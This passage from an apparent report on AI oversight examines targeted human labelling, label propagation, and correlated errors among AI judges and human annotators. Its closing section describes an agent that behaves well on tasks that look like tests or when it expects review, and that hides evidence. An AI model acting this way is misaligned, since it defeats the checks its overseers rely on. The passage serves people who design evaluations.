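| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeted human labelling did better than full human labelling, which the researchers attribute to filtering out noisy labels. How they used the human labels also mattered. In a separate test on HH-RLHF, accuracy was 75.7 per cent after five rounds without human labels. Adding human labels without the extra weight or the filtering gave 75.8 per cent, while the full method gave 87.7 per cent.

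The accuracy figures need some caution. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, put agreement between human annotators on HH-RLHF at about 63 per cent. A model is unlikely to predict such inconsistent labels with 90 per cent accuracy, so the test labels in the earlier study were probably more consistent. A small percentage can also mean many labels, since 6 per cent of 100,000 pairs is 6,000.

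Galatolo and Beloucif trained a linear probe on a model's activations using only 500 labelled pairs, then used the probe to label 50,000 more pairs and trained the model on the results. With a common training method called DPO, this usually worked better than training directly on the 500 pairs. It was about as good as training on 1,000 to 2,500 human-labelled pairs, or two to five times as many. But training on all 50,000 original labels worked better still, with every model and on all three data sets.

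Results with another training method, IPO, seemed to close this gap, but they are weak evidence that the probe's labels were good. IPO models trained on the probe's labels often beat those trained on all the original labels, but on two of the three data sets they lost to IPO models trained on random labels. An AI judge made most of these comparisons, although a small test with four human annotators found the same general pattern on HH-RLHF.

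### Labellers who share a mistake

The worked budget assumes that labellers make mistakes independently. If instead each group has a 2 per cent chance that the instructions lead every labeller to the same wrong name, the chance of at least one wrong name among 12 groups is at least 21 per cent, even with a thousand labels per group. Because the labellers would all agree, any such wrong name would look certain to be right.

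Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared mistakes reduce the value of a panel. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they provide about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent judges. Nine language models from seven families had an average correlation of 0.39 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, so they were worth only 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, while independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 per cent of the time.

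Other panels of AI judges also shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, and differences in model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 combinations of models and prompts provided as much evidence as about 2.6 independent ones. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so adding a model from a new family was more useful than adding a new prompt.

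People seem to be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. But the study defined the correct answer as the majority view of 100 people, so a mistake that most people shared would have counted as correct. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) compared crowd workers' labels with known answers and found several concepts on which the workers mostly agreed and were mostly wrong. On these ambiguous examples, the majority of nine workers was right less than half the time.

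The usual remedy is to add labellers who work separately. In the worked budget, a second team with its own instructions would need another 60 naming labels. If its misunderstandings were independent of the first team's, the chance that both teams misunderstood the same group would fall to about 0.5 per cent across all 12 groups. Disagreements between the teams would identify the names to recheck.

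That independence is hard to guarantee, because both teams may have the same training, rely on the same textbook or ask the same AI system for help. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) models labellers who can rely on AI assistance, so the quality of their labels depends on how much effort their pay encourages. If members of both teams copied one AI system's answers, their agreement would mostly measure that system's consistency.

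### Cases that experts cannot judge

Targeted methods send people the cases that are hardest for models, which may also be hard for people. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36 per cent of the images in ImageNet-Hard, a collection that is difficult for image classifiers, are mislabelled. A volunteer who examined 450 images from this and other collections marked 28 per cent as unclear. An expert reading an agent transcript may be unable to tell whether a change to a complicated program is a security flaw or an ordinary mistake.

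One approach is to learn from easier cases with known answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict whether a weak model's answers were right, using that model's activations. They trained the network on one set of questions with known answers, then used it to select which of the weak model's answers to trust on other sets. They then trained a stronger model on the trusted answers.

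On general-knowledge questions, one model's accuracy was 73.8 per cent before training. It rose to 74.7 per cent after training on randomly selected weak answers, 80.9 per cent after training on trusted ones and 81.2 per cent after training on correct ones. In six of eight comparisons, training on trusted answers worked as well as training on correct ones or better, within the precision of the test.

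The method worked less well when the task changed form, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. The researchers could measure that decline because they knew the answers to the new tasks. A company whose experts can't judge the hard transcripts couldn't measure it that way. Easy cases may also lack whatever makes the hard ones misleading, as the probes trained on number comparisons showed.

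Another reply is to wait and check the labels against what happens. A program that looked harmless may later leak data, and a forecast will eventually prove right or wrong. If the company keeps the experts' original labels, it can compare them with these outcomes and find mistakes that every expert shared. However, the outcomes arrive late, they reveal only harm that someone notices, and some harm is too serious to wait for.

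OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to build new tests. It discovered these failures only after the model had acted.

### Cases that a model recognises as checks

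A model may also behave differently when it recognises a check. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1 per cent of its ordinary tasks but never in tasks that look like tests. Staff could give it 299 artificial tasks, find no violations, and conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent. That conclusion would not apply to ordinary work. Using more experts or labelling more artificial tasks would not correct the mistake, because every label could already be right.

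Random samples of ordinary transcripts avoid part of this problem, because staff choose what to read after the agent has acted. The company can also look for conflict cases in its records before writing artificial ones. If it has to write some, it can base them on real tasks and compare the agent's behaviour on the real and artificial tasks. A large difference would be a warning, though it could also mean that the artificial tasks were easier.

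None of this works if the agent behaves well whenever it expects someone to read the transcript, or if it hides the evidence. Outcomes recorded outside the transcript, such as changes to files or attempts to use a password, can reveal some of these cases, but only if the agent can't alter the records and the harm leaves a trace in them.
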